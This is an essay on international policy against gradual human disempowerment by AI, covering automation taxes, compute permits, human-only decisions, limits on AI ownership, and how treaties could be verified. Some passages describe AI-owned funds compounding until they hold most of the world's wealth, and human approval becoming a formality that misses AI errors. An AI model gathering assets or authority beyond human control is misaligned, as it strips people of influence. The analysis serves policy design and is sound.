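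A tax on replacing workers with machines is harder to apply to new companies. A start-up that has never employed clerks hasn't replaced any, so the tax would favour it over an older rival that had dismissed its staff. To treat them equally, the tax office would need a standard estimate of how many people the start-up's work would otherwise require. That estimate would become less reliable as fewer firms used people to do the work.

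The tax might also shrink while people who care about human influence still wanted it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend some of the revenue on retraining, which would lower the rate the formula recommends. If retraining doubled the share of lost wages that workers recover, as in the earlier example, the rate would fall from 0.315 to 0.18. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the formula would recommend subsidizing automation. That makes sense as a correction for lost demand, but it does nothing to restore human influence in a town whose benefits office now runs without officials, even if all of them have found better jobs.

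A subsidy for human work would avoid the border problem. If the government paid firms 0.315 for each task that a person still did, they would again automate 35% of tasks. Their cost per unit would fall to 0.61, below that of foreign firms, so they would have no reason to leave. However, the government would have to raise about 0.20 per unit from other taxes, and trading partners might object to the subsidy. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue would pay for human participation in key sectors. Their version would let a government choose which human roles to support, whereas the automation tax would be the same for a judge's tasks as for a warehouse clerk's.

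### Tradable permits for computing power

A quota on inference would limit the total amount of work AI does, however cheap or capable it becomes. Plan A's cap-and-trade scheme is a quota of this kind, and it holds economic growth to about one doubling a year. Each country is allowed a fixed number of permits for computing power and robots, which companies buy and sell. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scheme isn't one of the plan's core principles, but it raises a huge amount of money for governments to distribute to citizens.

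*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes a passage in which countries agree to limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year, which may still be faster than the economy grows. They also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can monitor it. Under the agreement, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

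At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. The review puts that year's citizen's dividend at $45,000, so permits could plausibly pay for most of it. A quota could therefore support people's incomes very well, but it would also make a fee on machines the government's main source of revenue, with the risks that oil revenue brings.

The quota does much less to protect jobs. Employment in the scenario falls to 8% even with the cap in place, partly because the cap is so large. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a separate proposal to limit the computation used to run AI, estimates that a company answering 2.5 billion prompts a day uses around 10^27 operations a year. Five billion H100s could do more than ten thousand times as many.

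A much tighter cap would still protect only some jobs, because employers would use their permits where AI saved the most money per chip. Suppose AI needs a hundredth of a chip to replace a benefits officer and half a chip to replace a film animator, and both workers earn $50,000 a year. If a permit costs $1 million per chip per year, replacing the officer takes $10,000 in permits and replacing the animator takes $500,000. The ministry would replace its officer and the studio would keep its animator, even though the officer decides on benefits that families need to pay their rent.

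The insurer from the earlier examples shows how little computation an important job can take. If the 360 clerks it no longer needs each earned $60,000, the insurer would save $21.6 million a year while using about an eighth of an H100. The clerks would be cheaper only if a permit cost more than $170 million per chip per year. If the AI reasoned at length and used a thousand times as much computation per claim, that threshold would fall to about $170,000. Permit prices in Plan A could reach that level, but engineers would then have a strong incentive to reduce the computation the AI uses.

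*AI Cap-and-Trade* presents that incentive as a benefit because its goal is to make AI more efficient and reduce emissions. But a quota meant to limit delegation weakens as AI becomes more efficient, because each permit covers more work. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, much as they would with a training cap.

Small computers would be another gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would leave ordinary consumer chips alone unless their production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then require permits for those chips too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them. This exemption makes sense if the goal is to prevent a secret training project, which needs an enormous number of chips. But an office could run a modest model on its own computers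 and replace several people without needing a permit.

Countries would also have to divide the permits among themselves. The reviewer considers robots the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement so that they don't delay it. But the reviewer thinks 2032 is rather late for a cap, because they guess that AI will cause a large shock to employment in 2031.

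A quota may be most useful for controlling the speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's wage model, wages collapse when automation outpaces investment, and a limit on the supply of chips and robots could slow automation enough to prevent this. To protect a particular role, though, a government would have to refuse permits for that use, and a law requiring a person to do the job would be simpler.

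### Decisions that only people may make

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on human control over automated decisions. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor a system, interpret its results and override it, and must be aware that people tend to rely too much on AI. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* requires an employer or public office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

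These duties don't require a person to make the decision. A bank could let AI decide every loan application as long as a qualified employee could step in. The law's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources. A bank with 200 loan officers could therefore keep only a handful, as overseers. The Act comes closer to requiring human decisions for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must check a critical identification, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

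The oversight duty was due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and the Council postponed it, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports. It will now apply to uses such as hiring and lending from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The delay happened partly because technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. A bank therefore has no agreed standard for how much oversight is enough.

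Competition also played a part, at least in how politicians described the change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the language around the delay included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She believes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. People who want stronger human control would criticise the delay for the opposite reason. A rule about using AI faced the argument about foreign competitors before it had taken effect.

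Some laws reserve decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. AI may only help with the file. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy, though therapists can still use it for administrative work. But in October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

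Labour law can also protect people who already have jobs. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled in favour of a worker who was dismissed after the employer automated the map data collection he or she had been doing. The panel treated the adoption of AI as the company's own choice, not as an outside change in circumstances that could justify the dismissal. Such rulings make layoffs more expensive, but an employer can still leave a post empty when someone retires. The rulings would do little for young people if firms replace workers mainly by hiring fewer new ones.

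A decision reserved for humans can become a formality if one official signs a thousand AI recommendations a day. A stricter rule could limit how many cases each person decides. Suppose a bank receives 400,000 loan applications a year and each officer may decide no more than 20 a day. Over 220 working days, an officer could decide 4,400, so the bank would need 91 officers. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost about $18 per application. The bank might accept that cost on a mortgage, but not on a $200 loan.

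Reserving decisions for humans could support their wages as well as their authority. Chen lists legally required human involvement, physical tasks and social judgement among the limits on how much work AI can take over. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, people earn more than machines as long as a little over 9% of tasks still need them. Laws could in principle preserve such a share even if AI could do everything. But the reserved tasks would have to be essential to the economy and require substantial work, not just a quick signature.

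The need for an international agreement depends on which decision is being delegated to AI. Courts have no foreign rivals, so a country can insist on human judges without losing trade, though it will pay more for them. The same is largely true of welfare offices. If domestic firms had to have people make lending or hiring decisions, foreign companies could gain a cost advantage, but it would be small wherever those decisions were a minor part of the product's cost.

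Decisions about the use of force depend most on what other countries do. The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so rivals can agree on a narrow rule. A rule for drones or air defence would be harder to accept, because the side that waited for people to decide could lose a battle.

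Any list of decisions reserved for humans would leave most delegation to AI unrestricted. It might cover decisions by judges, loan officers and soldiers, but it could hardly cover every manager's choice of supplier or production target. Each of those choices looks minor, but together they determine much of what an economy produces.

### Limits on AI ownership and trading

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. An AI that owned a business could use the profits to buy computing power for itself, acquire other businesses and keep operating without any human involvement. The usual argument that people will stay in charge as owners would then no longer apply.

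Such a system could start small and still become important. Suppose AI-owned funds begin with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend half of their returns and reinvest the rest. If capital earns 10% a year, the funds will own half of all wealth after about 99 years. If it earns 50% a year, as it might in an economy transformed by AI, this will take about 25 years. The funds' share grows because they don't spend on food, housing or children, even if they invest no better than people do.

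AI can't legally own property today, so a treaty could begin with countries promising to keep it that way. They would give up little, because few firms currently gain anything from AI that owns itself. Agreement would also be easier now than after some country had attracted a profitable industry of such systems. If one country let AI own companies, and those companies could freely buy property elsewhere, that could undermine the rule for everyone. The other countries would therefore have to refuse to recognise those companies as owners.

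The promise would not cover most of the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An AI running the insurer's purchasing department could choose every supplier without owning anything, because the insurer legally owns the money and signs the contracts. A person could also own all the shares in a company in name only, never questioning what the AI system running it does.

Governments could go further by requiring a named person to answer for every account that an AI uses and to approve spending above a limit. The limit would have to apply to total spending over a period, since an AI could otherwise split a $1 million order into a hundred small ones. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI spends without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. These figures could help a government decide where to set the limit. But as a company's AI handled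 more of its business, approving large payments would take more time, and the company would have more reason to approve them all automatically.

A complete ban on AI in markets would be far more expensive than a ban only on AI trading on its own behalf. Software already places many of the orders on stock exchanges, and companies use it to set prices and manage deliveries. Firms would resist giving up these uses, but they would resist the narrower ban less because it would interfere with little of what they do now.

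### Why these measures may be only stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect measures to limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Such measures often mean forgoing benefits such as cheaper goods or faster services. The larger those benefits, the stronger the incentive to get around the measures, and companies may hand authority to AI whatever the law requires.

The tax example has the same pattern. If home firms get the tax revenue back, a tax that lowers automation to 52.5% leaves their costs only 0.01 per unit above those of foreign firms. The gap rises to 0.06 at 35% automation and 0.14 at 17.5%. Each further cut costs more than the last because it returns people to tasks where AI saves more money. A mild tax could therefore last much longer than a strict one, but it would preserve fewer human roles.

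Countries that restrain themselves alone may also lose ground. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible world in which the most powerful economies belong to the states whose people have the least influence. Those states could use their wealth to pressure the others, so Kulveit and colleagues think the success of such measures will depend on international coordination.

Their argument is strongest for rules that affect the cost of everything a country sells, such as a high automation tax. It is weaker for a requirement that judges be human, which would add little to the price of exports, and for a ban on AI ownership, which would affect few businesses today. An agreement could start with these cheaper rules. They might hold for decades, but they would barely affect the automation of ordinary businesses.

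Kulveit and colleagues see stopgaps as useful steps towards measures that strengthen people's influence directly. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They would also require AI systems or their output to be understandable, so that people could still understand and use law and science without relying on AI. A court could then refuse to apply a regulation that no human lawyer could understand.

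They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or even an attractive picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept real influence. Giving voters more direct power might not be enough, because a public whose opinions AI had shaped could vote for the wrong things. This makes it hard to say what a stopgap should lead to, and so harder to persuade governments to accept its downsides.

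### The difficulty with culture

Cultural delegation is the hardest kind to restrict. An automation tax could cover a newspaper that replaced its reporters, but not a reader who preferred an AI's summary to the newspaper. A quota on computing power would hardly affect AI companions, which need little of it for each conversation. A law that reserved decisions for people would not apply when a lonely person talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, because no employer or official makes that decision.

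A government could ban AI-written novels, set a minimum share of human-made songs on streaming services, or license AI companions. Officials would have to decide which works counted as human and which relationships were acceptable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states with this role would gain unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world. A ruling party could approve only the AI-written stories that flattered it, and the attempt to protect culture from AI would then weaken people's control over the state.

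Labels interfere less with expression. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have covered both new systems that generate content and certain older ones. Labels can help people find human work if they already want it, but they don't create that preference. Kulveit and colleagues also hope for cultural norms that favour human agency and discourage AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable. Parents, schools, artists and religious communities could promote such norms without government permission, and a treaty could do little more than leave them free to do so.

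## Could such an agreement be checked and kept?

A government is unlikely to give up cheaper public offices or more profitable industries unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and can respond if they aren't. Inspectors could probably learn enough to enforce a limit on training. Delegation to AI is much harder to check, because it happens in millions of workplaces, and whether a person or an AI really made a decision often depends on how carefully the person read the file.

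### Chips are easier to count than decisions

A large training run needs thousands of scarce chips, and most of these chips are in a few very large buildings. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that hiding an unapproved run from inspectors with access to the records, hardware and staff would be as hard as getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

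According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would need to check that what an operator declares about its chips is accurate and legal, and that the operator hasn't left anything out, such as secret work in a known data centre or an entire hidden one. They could use security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. A determined government could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

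*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is more pessimistic and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it takes place in software. That is a fair description of copying a finished model, which takes little equipment, but it is less convincing for frontier training, which needs industrial sites that cost billions of dollars.

Baker and colleagues' methods would also cover the use of AI on a similar scale, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Inspectors could check any rule about a measurable property of the models, code or data, including users' prompts and the AI's answers. For example, they could confirm that a company ran only approved models, blocked certain requests or stopped serving a model that had failed a safety test. Because the methods account for the use of all large groups of chips, they could also support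 a quota on inference.

But an inspector can't tell from a model, its data or its code whether a person made a decision. Suppose a bank's AI reads a loan application and recommends refusal. The data centre's records look the same whether a loan officer then studies the file for an hour, a loan officer accepts the recommendation at once, or the bank no longer employs one, so the inspector would have to visit the bank to find out.

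Much delegation would also be too small to notice. Two thousand H100 chips running for two months, a low estimate of what counts as "large-scale", could do a year's work for about 2,600 insurers like the hypothetical one above. Inspectors could see the total if all those insurers rented AI from one cloud company, but they would miss an insurer that used its own small server. Baker and colleagues mostly leave out such small uses, partly because checking them could mean intruding on ordinary computers. They suggest that chip security or network taps might eventually reveal small uses of a frontier model. That would work only if the model were confined to monitored chips, which openly available models are not.

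### Approval without oversight

A law could require a person to approve each important decision, but someone who approved everything an AI recommended would technically comply. Experiments suggest that even people who use their own judgement often fail to correct an AI's faults.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in only about 55% of cases, but their disagreement didn't prevent discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team.

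HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were racially biased, people's choices mirrored the bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. Many offices create the same problem by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation to overrule it.

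People don't always defer to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but then drifted back towards their old habits. How much people defer seems to depend on the task, the software and whether anyone holds them responsible.

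Human review can also make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better than people and improved it otherwise. As AI improves, a bank that is required to have a person approve decisions would therefore have more reason to prefer an officer who never intervenes.

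The officer may stop intervening anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention. Their skills can also fade, as apparently happened to the Polish endoscopy doctors.

A national regulator could do something about this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require evidence that oversight works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. Records of working time would also help, because they would show, for example, that an official who approved a thousand cases in an eight-hour day spent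 less than 29 seconds on each.

Foreign inspectors would find such tests much harder to carry out. They would have to enter another country's banks, tax offices and army, read confidential files and perhaps insert false cases to see whether anyone noticed. Few governments would agree to that, especially since the inspectors might work for a rival.

### What a country gains by automating alone

A secret training project usually brings benefits only if it finishes before anyone stops it, but automation brings them from the first day. A country that drops its automation tax lowers its firms' costs immediately, even if it announces the change openly. Inspections alone therefore wouldn't deter a country from dropping the tax, and other countries would have to remove the economic gain from doing so.

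A two-country extension of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's Layoff Trap model, with five firms in each country, shows how large the gain might be. Suppose the governments have agreed to keep automation at 35% of tasks and return the tax revenue to the firms, although each alone would prefer 52.5%. The table shows each country's gain in profit over no automation, as a percentage of a wage per task.

| | Country B keeps to 35% | Country B automates 52.5% |
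|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps to 35%** | A gains 6.1, B gains 6.1 | A gains 3.1, B gains 7.7 |
| **Country A automates 52.5%** | A gains 7.7, B gains 3.1 | A gains 4.6, B gains 4.6 |

Whatever B does, A earns about 1.5 points more by automating 52.5%. B faces the same choice, so without enforcement each ends up with 4.6 points instead of 6.1.

Dasdan finds the same pattern among firms that become more productive and can either shorten working hours or produce more. Suppose ten equal firms share a market profit of 100 before labour costs, and each pays 8 for labour. Productivity then doubles. If all ten halve their hours, each earns 10 − 4 = 6. If only one keeps its hours and doubles its output, it takes 18% of the market and earns about 10. If all ten double their output, market shares stay the same and each earns only 2. But Dasdan assumes that the extra market share is worth more than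 the extra labour costs. If labour cost 10 instead of 8, a firm whose rivals had all expanded would do slightly better by cutting its hours.

Repeated dealings can change the result. Suppose A expects B to stop restraining itself permanently once A breaks the agreement. Let T be A's gain from breaking it alone, R the gain when both keep it and P the gain when neither does. If δ is the weight A gives to the next period compared with this one, A does better by keeping the agreement when

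R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.5. A "period" is the time B needs to notice and respond. If A's government values next year's gains at 95% of this year's, B could take 13 years to respond and A would still keep the agreement. If A's government values them at only 70%, perhaps because of an election, B would have to respond within two years.

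According to Dasdan, this kind of cooperation requires patient players, a game that repeats indefinitely and perfectly observable actions. In the example, cooperation can survive imperfect observation. If B catches a violation in any given year with probability q and responds the next year, A keeps the agreement as long as q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is about 5% for the patient government and 43% for the impatient one. Rough statistics on employment and AI use might be enough to deter a patient government.

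The example probably makes restraint look too easy, because it assumes the gain stays the same every year. If automation lets a country invest more and grow faster, a late response won't take away its lead. But the example leaves out the value of people's wages and influence. A government that cared about these for their own sake might want to restrain automation even if its rivals didn't.

Threatening to abandon the whole agreement deters violations less when there are many countries. If there were ten, with one firm each, and one broke the agreement, each of the others would lose only 1.1 points. Giving up restraint in response would lose each of them another 3.8, so the country might reasonably expect them to tolerate the violation.

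A trade penalty avoids this problem because it harms only the country that broke the agreement. In the two-country example, a penalty that cost A's firms 1.5% of a wage per task would cancel their gain. But if only a tenth of their output went to countries that applied the penalty, the penalty on those exports would have to be ten times as high. Trade penalties therefore work best against countries that depend on exports, and less well against the United States or China, with their huge home markets.

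*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the production web story with a failed attempt at regulation. Several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, and automated companies announce that they will move. Other countries offer them tax breaks, since these companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. Governments then try to limit automation by treaty, but any country that cheats takes markets from the rest. The story illustrates how an agreement could fail but isn't evidence that it would. In the story, no group of countries taxes the cheats' exports, which would be the obvious response.

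Working hours in Europe provide some evidence on whether restraint can survive competition. Dasdan notes that Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800. He stresses the costs and signs of erosion, such as the many exceptions to France's 35-hour week. He also cites a Finnish study in which foreign trade drove out factories that paid a large share of their income to workers. Yet European hours have been fairly stable since the 1980s. Rich countries can apparently keep an expensive labour rule for decades without a treaty, at least when voters value what it gives them.

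### Six precedents

| Agreement | What others could observe | Who could punish | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum corporate tax | Company accounts and tax payments | Other countries, by collecting the missing tax | New revenue, even in tax havens, but partial exemptions for American companies |
| EU carbon border charge | Imports, plus emissions reported by foreign factories | The EU, at its own border | Pressure on exporters to price carbon; too early to measure the effect on emissions |
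| Montreal Protocol | Production, trade and gases in the air | Members, by refusing to trade | Near-elimination of the main ozone-destroying chemicals |
| International Labour Organization conventions | Laws and governments' own reports, but not most workplaces | Almost nobody | Shared standards that countries apply unevenly |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Very little | Nobody | A public commitment |
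| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons, but not how much their software decides | Nobody | No agreed treaty by the start of 2026 |

**The minimum corporate tax** sets a floor of 15% for companies with revenues above €750 million. If a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven that keeps the company's rate below 15% therefore gives up revenue that other countries can collect.

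The design has worked well enough that some low-tax countries now profit from it. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls. But *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) asks whether countries will now compete for companies in other ways, such as tax incentives.

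The United States got an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed that American companies would no longer face the two rules that let foreign governments collect missing tax on profits earned elsewhere. The companies still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits (EY, 2026). The official reason for the exemption, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes these profits robustly enough, but Congress had also considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the deal to abandoning the tax. An automation tax that hurt American AI companies could meet similar resistance.

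**The EU's carbon border charge** has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers are due to start buying certificates in February 2027 to pay for the emissions from making these goods, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. China and Turkey have expanded or prepared their own carbon markets, partly because of the charge.

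The EU can't inspect every foreign steelworks, so it asks producers for verified data. If they don't supply any, it uses standard estimates, which can be unfavourable. An automation charge could work similarly by assuming that a foreign product was fully automated unless its maker proved otherwise. Proof would be harder to get, though, because an auditor can calculate a steelworks' emissions from its fuel and materials but has no similar way to measure how much of the work on an insurance policy people did.

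The EU also exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. That leaves out about 90% of importers but only around 1% of the emissions. The minimum tax similarly exempts smaller companies. If large firms did most of the automation in an economy, governments could tax much of it without inspecting millions of firms.

**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made them, so governments could track production. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals. Grey and Segerie also credit the scientific consensus and the availability of alternatives for the treaty's success.

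Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Decisions made by AI leave no comparable trace.

Border charges on goods made with AI would face a problem that the protocol's members have already met. They considered banning products that countries outside it had made *with* the chemicals but that no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they concluded that this wasn't feasible.

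**International Labour Organization conventions**, which set standards on matters such as working hours and forced labour, most resemble a rule on human oversight, since both concern how employers run their workplaces. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States never ratified the 1919 convention on the 48-hour week. Governments report on their own compliance, and experts comment on the reports. Dasdan notes that the organisation lacks sanctions and that countries can endorse a standard publicly while enforcing it loosely to attract investment. Its members can recommend action against a country that defies an inquiry, as they did in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar, but they have very rarely done so.

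The US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons created no inspections or penalties, and neither country could easily check the other's launch procedures. Even if an officer gives the final order, an AI might write the warning and choose the options that the officer sees. The commitment may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

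Armies have more to gain from **autonomous weapons**, and UN talks on them have gone slowly. Governments began discussing such weapons in Geneva in 2014 under a rule that lets any country block a decision. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against. The Geneva group still entered 2026, the last year of its mandate, without an agreed treaty. A remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets can look identical, and Dasdan points out that telling them apart would mean inspecting software that armies want to keep secret.

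He also treats the growth of drone production in the Russia-Ukraine war as confirmation that competition overwhelms restraint. That is weak evidence about delegation in peacetime, because the two countries were already fighting and people still steered most of the drones.

### Designs that resemble the successes

The minimum tax and the Montreal Protocol gave governments something they could measure, a way to act without the violator's consent, and a reason to join. Governments could model an automation tax on the minimum tax if they based it on payroll instead of trying to count automated tasks. Companies under the minimum tax already report their payroll in each country, because the rules exempt some profit in proportion to it.

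For example, countries could agree to charge a large company a tax of 10% of the amount by which its payroll falls short of 30% of its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms). An insurer with €100 million of value added and a payroll of €10 million would be €20 million short and would owe €2 million. If its home country didn't collect the tax, the countries where it sold policies could. Such a tax would also remove the advantage that start-ups have under a tax on replaced workers.

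Payroll is a crude measure, though. Oil companies and chip makers have small payrolls for their size for reasons unrelated to AI. More importantly, a company could employ thousands of people to carry out an AI's instructions and owe no tax. The tax could support wages and help preserve governments' interest in keeping people employed, but it wouldn't show whether people or AI were in charge. The United States would also have to support the tax, or at least tolerate it.

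A quota on inference has more in common with the Montreal Protocol, since few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can count the chips in large data centres. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement. A quota would be the easiest limit on delegation to check, though it would do little for the benefits officer.

Countries could use their own company registers and courts to enforce a ban on ownership by AIs, without sending inspectors into foreign offices. Nominal human owners would remain a loophole.

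Human-oversight rules look more like labour conventions, so an international version would probably be weak. Rules for judges and benefits officers don't need an international agreement, and a country's own regulators can test whether those people still make the decisions. Rules for military decisions do need one, and the agreements with the best prospects are narrow promises that each side would mostly want to keep anyway, such as the one on nuclear weapons.
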